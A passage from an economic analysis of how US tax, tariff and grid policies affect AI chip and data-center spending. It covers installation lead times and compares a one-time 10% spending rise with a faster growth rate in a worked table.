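Buyers also wait months between ordering chips and using them. Manufacturers make the processors about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships, and the chip then takes roughly one to two quarters to start work in a data center. Even if its maker had started at once, a server ordered the week Trump signed the tax law would have begun operating between late January and late April 2026. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, cut its installation time from about three months to a few weeks during 2025. A developer that still has to build the data center needs longer, and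 the largest sites take up to two years from empty land to operation.

The time it takes to install chips postpones the gain from ordering them earlier but doesn't reduce it. If a policy leads a company to order chips five weeks sooner, the chips start running five weeks sooner, whether installation takes one month or six. But if the data center is still waiting for power, chips that arrive early sit idle.

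The effect on model capabilities is probably smaller than the effect on training capacity. Developers also improve their models with better training methods and data, so they would have made up for a 10% difference in computing power in less time than the growth of computing power alone implies.

### A one-time rise and faster growth

All of these conversions assume that a policy raises the level of spending once without changing its growth rate. The effect of a change in the growth rate would compound over time. The table compares two policies, starting from spending of $100 billion that grows 70% a year. One raises spending by 10% immediately and permanently, and the other raises growth from 70% to 75%.

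| Year | Baseline ($bn) | One-time 10% rise ($bn) | Lead (months) | 75% growth ($bn) | Lead (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 110 | 2.2 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 170 | 187 | 2.2 | 175 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 289 | 318 | 2.2 | 306 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 491 | 540 | 2.2 | 536 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 835 | 919 | 2.2 | 938 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1,420 | 1,562 | 2.2 | 1,641 | 3.3 |

The one-time rise adds more dollars each year, but its lead never exceeds 2.2 months. Faster growth adds about 20 days to its lead every year and overtakes the one-time rise during the fourth year. In an example from Epoch AI, two developers start with a combined 20% of the world's computing power. If they quadruple theirs every year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

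Pull-forward gives the smallest gain. If companies buy $10 billion of the next year's servers early, they spend $110 billion in year 0 and $160 billion in year 1. This puts spending 2.2 months ahead of the baseline in year 0 and 1.4 months behind it in year 1. Developers can use some servers earlier, but they end up with no more computing power than they would have had anyway.

The tax deduction and the tariffs change the cost of a server by a roughly fixed percentage, so they should mainly change the level of spending. Faster grid connections could raise the growth rate of spending if electricity is the main limit every year and the country keeps adding it more quickly. A policy could also raise growth indirectly if data centers built earlier bring in revenue that pays for more.

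Computing capacity has not visibly grown faster since the policy turn. Quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, though it is not statistically significant. Shortages of memory and packaging could be hiding an effect of policy on demand. A policy that added five percentage points to capex growth could also easily go unnoticed, because TrendForce expects that growth to fall by 46 points between 2026 and 2027.

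The growth rate may also fall because the sums are becoming very large. AI capex is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that its rapid growth will continue after 2026. If growth slowed to 20% a year, a company still spending 10% more because of the policy would be six months ahead of its baseline instead of two, even though the policy's percentage effect on its spending had not changed.
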